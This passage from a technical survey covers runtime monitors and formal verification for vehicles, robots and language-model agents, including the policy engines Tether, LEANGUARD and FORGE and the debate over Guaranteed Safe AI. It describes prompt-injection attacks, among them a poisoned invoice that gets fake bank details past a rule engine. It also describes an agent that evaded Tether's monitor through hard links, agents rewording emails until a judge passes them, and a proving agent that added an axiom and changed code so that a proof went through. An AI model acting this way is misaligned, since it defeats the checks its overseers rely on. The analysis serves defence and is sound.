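Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 110 steps, but the hill may be steeper than the proof assumes. In the other, the underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, and one of its fins sometimes sticks. The table shows how well each monitor distinguished safe outcomes from unsafe ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

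| Monitor | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or current state only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fit of the model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The combined monitors did better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need data recorded from both monitors together, but developers can build the monitors for the product method separately.

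An alarm did not always mean danger. When an assumption failed, the outcome was still safe 18% of the time for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem. In its worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both simulations. Calibrating the monitors more conservatively removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly reduced it for the car, because one of the car's monitors became less conservative in its highest-confidence predictions. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than to decide whether the system is safe.

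### Checking a neural certificate along the way

Some safety arguments depend on a neural network that nobody has fully verified, such as one trained to serve as a barrier function. The network is a valid certificate only if it meets the barrier conditions everywhere they apply, and proving that for a large network can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the conditions only where the system could go next.

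At each step, their monitor uses the current state and the command limits to calculate a region containing every state the system could reach within a lookahead period. If this region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier conditions along the part of the certificate's boundary inside the region. If a condition fails there, the monitor raises an alarm and can start the fallback.

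Suppose the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and must guarantee the certificate for the next h seconds. Each check must cover 2ε + h seconds, because it may take up to ε seconds to finish and its result must remain valid until the next result is ready. If every check finishes within ε seconds and the region contains the system's path, a pass means the certificate's conditions hold along the path for at least the next h seconds.

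In the test, one satellite approached another, and four networks were candidates for the certificate. A program that verifies whole networks approved the two smallest in 50 and 253 seconds and rejected the largest in 6 seconds. It had not finished checking the fourth after two hours. The researchers then ran their monitor from 323 random starting states. It raised no alarms for the two approved networks. For the rejected network, it raised an alarm in 5 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The monitor also found violations in the network the program had not finished checking.

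A longer lookahead gives the fallback more time, but the region then includes more states that the system will never reach, so more of the alarms may be unnecessary. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands to the satellite. However, the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average can't establish.

The method checks the certificate but not whether the equations of motion match the real satellite. It predicts the region from the same equations as before, so a thruster weaker than they assume could let the satellite leave the region without triggering an alarm. Engineers would still need a model monitor to detect that.

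### Alarms that come too late

No monitor can detect a departure from the model before it affects a measurement. On the wet road, the car accelerates normally, so the model monitor has nothing to detect until the fallback starts to brake. A tenth of a second later, the monitor raises a correct alarm, but the car is 32.0 m from the obstacle and needs 49.0 m to stop. The fallback is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm can't prevent the crash.

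Sensor noise can delay the alarm further. If the speed sensor may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, even a monitor with a running estimate can need about a second to rule out sensor error. The car travels another 18 m in that time.

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery, one for each monitor. When the controller monitor rejects a command, the fallback can replace the command before it has any effect, so J still holds after the next cycle. The model monitor can reject a motion only after it has happened. The theorem for this case assumes that the fallback took over as soon as the motion began to depart from the model, before any monitor could have detected the departure. It also assumes that the system then moves as the model predicts, although the alarm means that the model may be wrong.

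An alarm can still prevent an accident if the departure appears during normal operation. Suppose the earlier spacecraft has only 80% of its rated thrust in both directions and is 16 m from the object, approaching at 4 m/s. The learned controller commands full acceleration for a tenth of a second. The speed rises to 4.08 m/s instead of 4.10 m/s, and a sufficiently precise sensor reveals the fault. The spacecraft now needs 10.4 m to stop and has 15.6 m, so an immediate switch to the fallback avoids a collision. Without the alarm, the Simplex monitor would have let the spacecraft keep accelerating until it needed its full rated thrust to stop in time.

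An alarm is useful only if it comes while the fallback can still rescue the real system. Engineers can sometimes get the alarm in time by testing an assumption early. For example, a car could brake hard for a tenth of a second when rain starts, which would slow it by at most 0.6 m/s. If the nearest obstacle is at least 50 m away at the start of the test, the car can still stop from 20 m/s on the wet road. But the result applies only to the stretch of road where the car braked, and the next stretch may be icy.

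Late alarms are useful too. If a car with weak brakes has plenty of room, it stops safely and nobody learns that the braking figure is wrong. A model monitor would record the difference between assumed and actual braking, and the operator could correct the figure in every car of that type before one of them has to stop in less room.

Assumption monitors therefore work best against faults that show up in normal operation, such as a miscalibrated thruster or a gradually weakening actuator. They help little with sudden changes, or with errors in a quantity that is tested only in an emergency, such as the tyres' maximum grip. For those, engineers need to use a conservative value in the proof before the car sets off.

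### The monitor's own assumptions

A model monitor also relies on its sensors. Mitsch and Platzer assume that each sensor's error stays within its stated bound, and suggest combining several sensors to correct faulty readings. This requires a separate argument that the program combining them gives an accurate result. The monitor will also accept an attacker's readings if they match the model. More generally, no monitor can distinguish two states that produce the same measurements.

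Confidence monitors have a similar weakness, because their calibration holds only for conditions like those in the recorded runs. Ruchkin and colleagues leave monitoring the monitors' own assumptions to future research. Adding monitors can't remove every assumption, since each new monitor depends on some information it can't check.

A model monitor can still replace a difficult assumption with an easier one. Nobody can test the grip of every road in advance, but engineers can measure the error of a speed sensor in a laboratory. The replacement helps most if the two assumptions are likely to fail for different reasons. A monitor that uses the car's only distance sensor gives little protection against a fault in that sensor, but one that also checks the sensor's readings against wheel speed could detect many such faults.

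The rest of the system also has to react when a check fails. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component mark its output as unknown or degraded when one of its assumptions fails. A distance sensor in fog would then report that it has no reliable reading, and the car's monitor could switch to the fallback instead of calculating with a wrong distance.

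## From the proved design to the running code

The braking monitor's rule is a formula over real numbers, and its proof assumes that the car carries out each decision within 0.1 s. The car's computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, shares its processor among several programs and runs compiled machine code. A correct formula can therefore become a faulty program. Platzer notes that even ModelPlex monitors, which come with a proof, can't run directly on a computer because they use real arithmetic.

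### One monitor from formula to machine code

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a pipeline that carries a safety proof from the design down to machine code. Their main example is a small robot that drives towards obstacles. It can set its speed to anything from zero to a maximum V, stops almost at once, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. If d is the distance to the obstacle and v⁺ is the speed the untrusted controller proposes, the monitor's main condition is

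**(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.**

The robot may drive only if it could travel at full speed until the next decision without reaching the obstacle. With a full speed of V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s between decisions, it needs 5.5 cm of clearance.

The program stores these quantities as 32-bit whole numbers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion. The robot measures speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so their product is in micrometres and the condition becomes d ≥ 55,000.

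A careless conversion can reverse a monitor's decision. Suppose the braking car's monitor stored its speed in millimetres per second and squared it as a signed 32-bit integer. Just above 46.3 m/s (167 km/h), the square would be too large to fit, and most processors would return a negative number. The calculated stopping distance would then be negative, so the monitor would permit acceleration right up to the obstacle.

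VeriPhy avoids this by storing a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and turning any overflow into infinity. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, if the limits on a distance are 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the comparison "at least 5.5 cm" is unknown, so the program uses the fallback. This occasionally causes a needless stop. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever this arithmetic returns "true", the original formula over real numbers is also true.

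The proof for the compiled program still assumes exact sensor readings. The robot's distance sensor could be wrong by 3 cm, which a safety margin covered, but it detected obstacles only about 94% of the time.

The robot also moves between checks. The design proof covers every moment of that motion because it uses a differential equation, but the running program has only its measurements. After each one, it checks the time t⁺ since the last decision and the new distance d⁺:

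**0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)**

The second part means that the robot has enough room for the rest of the permitted time. The theorem about the running program covers only the states the program measures. The program might miss something that ran into the robot and bounced away between two checks, so safety between checks still depends on the equation of motion.

VeriPhy then writes the monitor in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the CakeML program follows the interval version of the design, and this one proof covers every monitor the pipeline produces. As long as the machine code detects no departure from the model, the robot is in a safe state at every check. The theorem allows the program to stop if it runs out of memory, so engineers have to make sure that the motors then stop too.

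The lowest layer is the hardware and the code that communicates with it. About 150 lines of specification describe six external functions, including one that must return the true sensor values and one that must carry out the chosen command. Users write these functions, and the proof doesn't cover them. If a driver used the wrong unit, an obstacle could appear ten times as far away and every proof would still pass. VeriPhy also assumes that the untrusted controller can't write to the monitor's memory, and that the cores of two provers, a handwritten parser and an arithmetic solver are correct.

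In a test on the real robot, a faulty controller made the robot speed up near an obstacle. The monitor took over when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

### When a check takes effect too late

VeriPhy's theorems don't establish that the program runs fast enough. The robot needed 180 to 220 milliseconds per cycle, mostly because of a slow sensor driver. The program clears unused memory after every cycle to make its running time more predictable, and it reports a violation if a cycle takes longer than ε.

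In the braking rule, T has to cover the whole time from one measurement until the brakes can respond to the next. If the monitor runs every 0.1 s and the sensor, computer and brakes together need another 0.2 s to act on a reading, T is 0.3 s. An engineer who counts only the monitor's interval might set it to 0.1 s.

The effect is the same as when the learned controller slowed the monitor to one check every 0.3 s. A car that accelerates from 20 m/s at the usual threshold of 36.01 m covers 20 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3²/2 = 6.09 m in that time and reaches 20.6 m/s. It then has 29.92 m left but needs 20.6²/12 = 35.36 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at

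**√(20.6² − 12 × 29.92) ≈ 8.1 m/s (29 km/h).**

This crash can happen even if the formula, the arithmetic and the compiler are all correct. With T = 0.3 s, the same rule would have required 41.45 m, and the car would have stopped in time.

A runtime check of the cycle time would detect the delay too late to prevent this crash, so engineers must establish an upper limit on the delay in advance and reserve enough processor time for the monitor. Measurements alone are weak evidence for such a limit, since they may not include the slowest case.

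### Checking each translation with a bisimulation

Engineers often have to work with a translator that has no correctness proof. NASA uses one for Copilot, a language for writing monitors (unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant). This compiler turns each monitor into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks the generated program after each translation.

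One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on when the average is below 18°C and off when it is above 21°C. The Copilot version describes the temperatures as an endless sequence. The C version keeps only five values in an array, overwrites the oldest with each new reading, and uses an index to track which is oldest.

The tool uses a bisimulation to show that the two versions behave alike. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems. From any pair of related states, for every step that either system can take, the other can take a step that has the same visible effect and leaves the two systems in related states again. If the starting states are related, an observer who sees only the visible effects cannot tell the systems apart.

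For the thermostat, two states are related if the array, read from the oldest value onwards, matches the current five values of the sequence. Both versions start with five values of 19.5°C. If the next reading is 38.2°C, the average rises to 23.2°C and both turn the heating off.

CopilotVerifier starts from five unknown values that match in both versions, works out one step of each version, and uses an automatic logic solver to prove that the new states match and that both versions give the same heating commands. Because the values and the time are arbitrary, the proof covers every step of every run. The thermostat needs five small proofs for the starting values and 44 for the step, 30 of which show that the C program stays within its array.

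While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found faults in Copilot and cite eight. Two caused unsafe memory access, four produced incorrect or invalid C code, and two gave an operation different meanings in the two languages. In one of these last two, the C code calculated the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, so a monitor using this function could classify a stationary object as moving. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight. They also test Copilot with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory faults.

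NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors checked in this way. The monitors warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The table compares what the two approaches establish.

| Question | VeriPhy | CopilotVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule keep the system safe? | Proof for a model of the motion | Outside its scope |
| Is the arithmetic accurate? | Proof that the intervals contain the real values | By default, proof only that both versions use the same decimal operations in the same order |
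| Does the program match the monitor? | One proof for all monitors, down to machine code | A separate proof for each monitor, down to the compiler's intermediate code |
| Does it run on time? | Runtime check of the cycle length | Random tests and measurements in the drone project |
| Do the drivers and connected code behave? | Assumption | Assumption |

CopilotVerifier relies on the C compiler Clang and on a model of Clang's intermediate code. It checks a version compiled without optimisation, although users may choose different compiler settings for the version they fly. It also assumes that the functions the monitor calls, such as the one that turns on the heating, never overwrite the monitor's memory.

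Bohrer and colleagues chose a verified compiler partly because checking each translation separately can be brittle. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a monitor divides 150 by 255 and the compiler replaces the division with its result. The checking tool may then reject a correct program because the operations no longer match. Such a rejection takes time to resolve but doesn't make the system less safe. The whole project took just under a year, which is modest for compiler verification.

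### AI agents and the cost of proofs

People used to write almost all such proofs by hand. The C compiler CompCert took many person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how the AI agent Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct. Researchers guided it and reviewed the result but wrote none of the formal proof.

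In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify a much larger program, xv6, which is a Unix-like operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They built the logical framework and completed the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines, in 102 days. They found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel.

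The proof covers the exact machine code that the computer runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Such a proof would be very tedious for people to maintain, because even a small change to the source can move instructions and addresses throughout the program. But agents repaired the proofs within several hours of each change. The same approach could let monitor developers verify the optimised code they install, whereas CopilotVerifier relies on the compiler to produce that code correctly.

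Other results suggest that costs will keep falling. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that general coding agents outperform specialised proof systems. *RAIN* (2026) describes a newer specialised agent that proved over 90% of the statements it attempted in a recent software project, at a much lower cost than general agents. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

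### What a cheap proof still depends on

A prover checks the 1.6 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them, but people do have to read the theorem and the model and decide whether they describe what matters. The xv6 theorem, for example, specifies which outputs are allowed but doesn't guarantee that any output will appear, so a kernel that never gave a monitor any processor time could satisfy it. Before agents can prove that a monitor runs on time, somebody has to write the deadline into the theorem and add timing to the hardware model.

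Agents can also prove a statement that is too weak. In the xv6 project, a theorem about crash safety assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it established nothing about files that had changed before a crash. A project document mentioned this, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and found out only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. In another case, an agent missed a bug, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof.

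Kaashoek and Zeldovich limit these risks by configuring the build to list every axiom the main theorem uses. They also don't have to check every intermediate specification closely, because the prover rejects the main theorem's proof if those specifications don't fit together.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, give a small example of a misleading translation in *The proof is in the spec*. An AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false claim becomes provable. They also cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

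Provers can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected the soundness of the prover Lean, and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

Errors in a hardware model are harder to find if they make the proof easier. The xv6 project exposed an error in the official model of RISC-V processors. The model allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another had deleted, and the researchers noticed because they couldn't complete a proof. If the model had left out something that real processors do, the proof might have succeeded. To look for such omissions, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, then checked that their model allowed every result they observed.

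A developer could run into the same problem with the braking car. If the real delay is 0.3 s, the 36.01 m threshold is unsafe, so an agent can't prove that it's safe. But the agent could complete the proof by adding the assumption that T is at most 0.1 s. The prover would accept the proof, and the car would still hit the obstacle at 8.1 m/s.

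## Monitors around language-model agents and the dispute over world models

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, send an email or change a record. A policy engine is a monitor for these calls. Before a call takes effect, the engine compares it with written rules and often with a record of what the agent has already done.

Monitoring is easier in several ways when the agent acts through software. A tool call either happens or doesn't, so engineers need no equation of motion to describe what happens between two checks. Refusing a call usually leaves the files as they were, so the monitor rarely needs a fallback. Engineers can also put a check on each documented route a program can use to reach a file or the network.

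Companies already offer such monitors. In 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to block calls that break a company's rules, followed in December (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026). AWS writes that enforcement at its agent gateway covers the tool traffic routed through it, which is the no-bypass condition. It adds that the approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent.

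### How Tether checks a command

A single command can start a script that opens dozens of files and contacts several servers, and the text of the command may reveal none of this. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, therefore run each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, while a local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
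2. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. A monitor written in the language of the prover Lean checks each action against the policy.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

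The proxy often can't hold a network request until the last step, because the program needs the reply. It forwards the request once the policy allows everything the command has done so far, and the request can't be recalled after that.

The monitor keeps a security label for every file and one for the agent's context, the text the agent is working from. When a file is copied, the copy gets the same label. When the agent reads a file into its context, the monitor adds the file's label to the context, and anything the agent writes afterward also gets that label. Suppose a company's server inventory is sensitive, a status report is public, and the policy lets the agent upload only public files.

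| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Blocked |

The first and third commands are identical, so an engine that judges each call by itself can't allow one and block the other. An engine that keeps only a log of past calls can distinguish them, but its rules must describe every route the data might take. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m ways of copying a file, rules for chains of up to k copies need m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three ways and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still get past them. With labels, one rule covers chains of any length.

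Isolate can't observe what a program does with data in memory. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Isolate treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms, but it prevents the agent from using a script to hide that it copied data.

### What Lean has checked and what only tests support

In Tether's threat model, the attacker may control the agent completely, run any command and know the whole policy. The attacker may also control the agent indirectly through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. But the attacker can't alter or bypass the monitor. Sistla and colleagues trust the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the proxy, Isolate and Lean, and they exclude attacks that break out of the sandbox.

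Lean has checked two groups of theorems. The first concerns the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. The second is seven guarantees about the policy used in the experiments, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. One guarantee is that if the agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its context. Another is that sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services. These theorems cover sequences of any length, and seven short statements are easier for a person to review than 24 interacting rules.

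These theorems are all about abstract actions, and no proof establishes that Isolate translates real system calls into the right ones. If Isolate doesn't track one of the many ways Linux can move data between files, a copy of the inventory keeps the label "public", and the monitor applies its rule correctly but to a false label. This translation plays the same role in Tether as the connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

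Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with a program that generated random workflows with known data flows, carried out each step by a randomly chosen mechanism, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. An early version of Isolate missed hard links, which give a file a second name, and 40% of the attacks succeeded. After two rounds of repairs, none did, but the experiment covered only ten tasks in a simple artificial environment.

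The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two collections of software-engineering tasks, some of which included a hidden sabotage task. For comparison, the researchers ran Auto Mode, a monitor in which a language model judges each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
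| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. But the comparison favored Tether. It included only runs in which Isolate can trace and translate every action. The researchers had also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so both of Tether's figures may be worse on new tasks.

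Even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% is inconvenient if attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, Tether would raise about 470 false alarms for each attack. Of the 74 false alarms in the test, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and a user might want to know about those edits. Another 17 came from operations such as whole-disk searches, which opened secret files whether or not the agent needed their contents.

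Isolate doesn't trace processes that continue in the background after a command ends, or follow data through a database. Tether can refuse both, but only by also refusing many ordinary tasks. It can't refuse attacks that depend on meaning in the same way. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other need somebody to judge the content of what the agent wrote.

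### What other engines guarantee

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks calls to business software, such as "refund this order". Each call already specifies its action and target, so it doesn't have to infer them from system calls. It allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check ran without an error. A requirement can depend on earlier events, such as the customer having confirmed this exact exchange.

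Lean has checked that the engine's decisions always match an independent definition of these rules in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. This rules out mismatches between the program and the policy's intended meaning, which Tether's general theorems don't address. The theorem doesn't establish whether the facts supplied to the engine are true. In the experiments, another language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and its mistakes sometimes produced false records of consent. When that happened, the engine applied its rules correctly but allowed a call that no customer had approved.

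On a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. When the engine told guarded agents why it had refused a call, they completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% for unguarded agents, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second benchmark, where the agents could only read data, the success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecommunications tasks, which rarely require changes to data, the protection barely reduced task completion.

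*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes a lighter approach, supported by tests. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before a transfer to someone outside the family. The conditions are ordinary program functions written by a person or a language model. For instance, a function can check whether an agent is about to delete files by searching the agent's code for the usual delete command. It would miss code that deletes files in another way, whereas Tether would detect the deletion itself. In tests on risky code, hand-written rules caught over 90% of cases and rules written by a language model caught 87%.

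A theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has the same form as the theorems for physical controllers. It assumes that the monitor intercepts the agent's actions and extracts the right facts from them, but it assumes nothing about the language model.

### A rule that works exactly and misses the harm

Those facts are also where the difficulty of digital systems lies. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe an engine called FORGE, which records which documents and messages may have influenced each action. One of their rules protects against planted instructions:

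**Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)**

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted text may have influenced it, and it may carry secret data. FORGE is guaranteed to enforce this rule if it intercepts every relevant action and records these facts correctly. In five trials, an agent received a planted instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The rule stopped all five attempts, while prompting the agent not to leak data stopped none.

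Suppose a company adopts this rule for an agent that reads suppliers' documents. An attacker hides text in one invoice instructing the agent to tell the accounts department that the supplier has a new bank account. The account belongs to the attacker.

| Email | Leaves the company | Untrusted influence | Carries a secret | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger plans to an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
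| Summary of a supplier's document to a colleague | No | Yes | No | Sent |
| False bank details to the accounts department | No | Yes | No | Sent |

The engine enforces the rule exactly, and the company still pays the attacker. The last two emails have the same entries in every column, so no rule based on these three facts can allow the summary and block the fraud. This is the extreme case of Wan and colleagues' theorem about states that look alike. A better prover wouldn't help, because the emails differ in what their sentences mean.

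The company could forbid all internal emails that outside text has influenced, but then the agent could no longer summarise suppliers' documents. It could instead put the check at the harmful action, for example by having the payment software refuse any transfer to a new account until an employee has telephoned the supplier. This works when the harm depends on an action that another system can block. It doesn't work for bad medical advice, which can do harm as soon as a patient reads it. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

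Another option is to let a model judge the meaning. Policies in *Sapien* (2026) can include conditions in ordinary language, which a language model evaluates. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service Google is previewing, in which a judge model blocks tool calls. Such a judge can tell a summary from a fraud. But the guarantee then depends on the judge's error rate, and an agent can reword a rejected email until one version passes.

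### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The bank-details example raises the question of whether engineers could extend the model to include the harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme in this direction, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The theorem has the same form as the one for the braking car, but the world model could cover far more than a car and an obstacle.

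Much of the proposal's appeal is that checking a proof is easier than finding one. People could have a powerful, untrusted AI system write the world model and the proof, then check the proof with a small, trusted program. They could also inspect and criticise the world model line by line, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. Testing offers no comparable protection against a system that behaves well only during tests. The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, because it can be cautious, like the one with the weakest plausible brakes.

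Andrew Dickson (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds object that this moves the difficulty into validating the world model. Engineers would need tests to justify the proof's main assumption, even if they wanted a proof because they distrusted tests. Nobody has an adequate model of the cells and societies involved in the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or mass manipulation. A capable system that searched for plans the verifier accepts could also exploit the model's errors, as planners can with learned world models.

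Cautious assumptions don't easily solve this problem. Engineers can assume the weakest plausible brakes when they model a vehicle, but they have no comparable worst case for how a person will respond to an email. If the model includes every possible response, any email might lead to a disastrous payment, so the verifier would approve none of them.

Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 proposal, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders accept that every guarantee is relative to a model, but reply that a useful model can be much narrower than a simulation of the world. An AI system that manages a power grid, for example, needs a model of the grid and not of everyone who uses electricity. Defenders also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. A developer who relies on tests assumes that real use will resemble the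 tests, and usually nobody writes that assumption down. If the model is explicit, critics at least have specific assumptions to challenge.

The strength of the objection depends on the system being modelled. It is weak for a file system, because people can compare the model with documents and source code, and Tether shows that useful guarantees are possible there. It is stronger but manageable for a power grid, since engineers can measure the equipment, add margins and monitor the assumptions. It is decisive at present for the effect of a conversation on a lonely teenager. The defenders' reply is convincing for narrow systems, but guarantees limited to those systems would not protect against an AI system that does its harm through people or biology.

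The British research agency ARIA funds work on this approach. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical digital and physical systems. By September 2026, some of its theory projects had closed, including one on the core mathematical representation. Others were still active, including an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents, and new funding for cybersecurity was open.

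The theory projects still aim to produce languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, much as the 2024 proposal describes. But the programme's main aim is for AI agents to model and verify infrastructure, and its open funding is for the field where models are easiest to check, which is a sensible place to start. Success there would support the defenders' claim about narrow systems but would not answer Dickson's objection about biology and society. A verified model of a real power grid that stayed accurate through years of operation would be stronger evidence.

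### What the impossibility results imply for a monitor

Recent results about the limits of proof don't rule out all proofs about AI. In June, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unproved. This doesn't make any particular safety theorem unprovable, and the proof about the braking car is complete. NIST presents its result as support for continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security. The result is therefore an argument against treating a set of rules as final, but not against enforcing rules with a monitor.

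Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI models can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, which means it never certifies a misaligned model.
- It is complete, which means it certifies every aligned model.
- It is tractable, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

One part of the argument uses established results about computation. Checking a property of a neural network exactly can take impractically long in the worst case. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what systems compute if those systems can carry out any computation. The other part concerns testing. Suppose a model answers 1 for every input above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between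 those values, so a tester who doesn't try an input in that range can't tell them apart.

The proof of this second part covers only verifiers that learn about a model by querying its outputs, so it limits testing but not every kind of analysis. A verifier that reads the threshold from the model's parameters can settle the question immediately. Agarwal also shows that a procedure can have any two of the three properties.

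A monitor's safety theorem covers aligned and misaligned agents alike, so the monitor doesn't have to determine which kind it is dealing with. The tradeoff is some loss of completeness, since the monitor sometimes blocks harmless actions. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that sorts arbitrary programs into safe and unsafe ones, but engineers can still build a program with a known property. For example, if a wrapper deletes every outgoing email, the wrapped program provably sends none, whatever it contains.

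The same obstacle arises when the proposed action is a program. Suppose an agent proposes adding code to a hospital's records system, and the rule is that the code must never reveal a patient's data to the wrong person. Running the code once in a sandbox shows only what it does today with one set of inputs. To decide whether arbitrary code would break the rule on any future input, the monitor would need an algorithm that Rice's theorem rules out.

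The monitor can avoid the problem by requiring the agent to supply a proof with its code and rejecting any code without a valid one. Checking a proof is a routine computation. The monitor will then reject some harmless code whose author couldn't find a proof, although AI agents are making that less common. Somebody still has to define "the wrong person" in terms of the hospital's records, which may not yet show that a doctor has just taken over a patient from a colleague.

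## From a proof to a safety claim that can be certified

A proof that a monitor is correct does not give a failure rate, but the authorities that approve aircraft ask for one. Their target for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, comes from the number of failures expected over a fleet's lifetime. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. To expect fewer than one such failure in the fleet's lifetime, engineers must keep the rate of each kind below about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

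### Turning a proof into a probability

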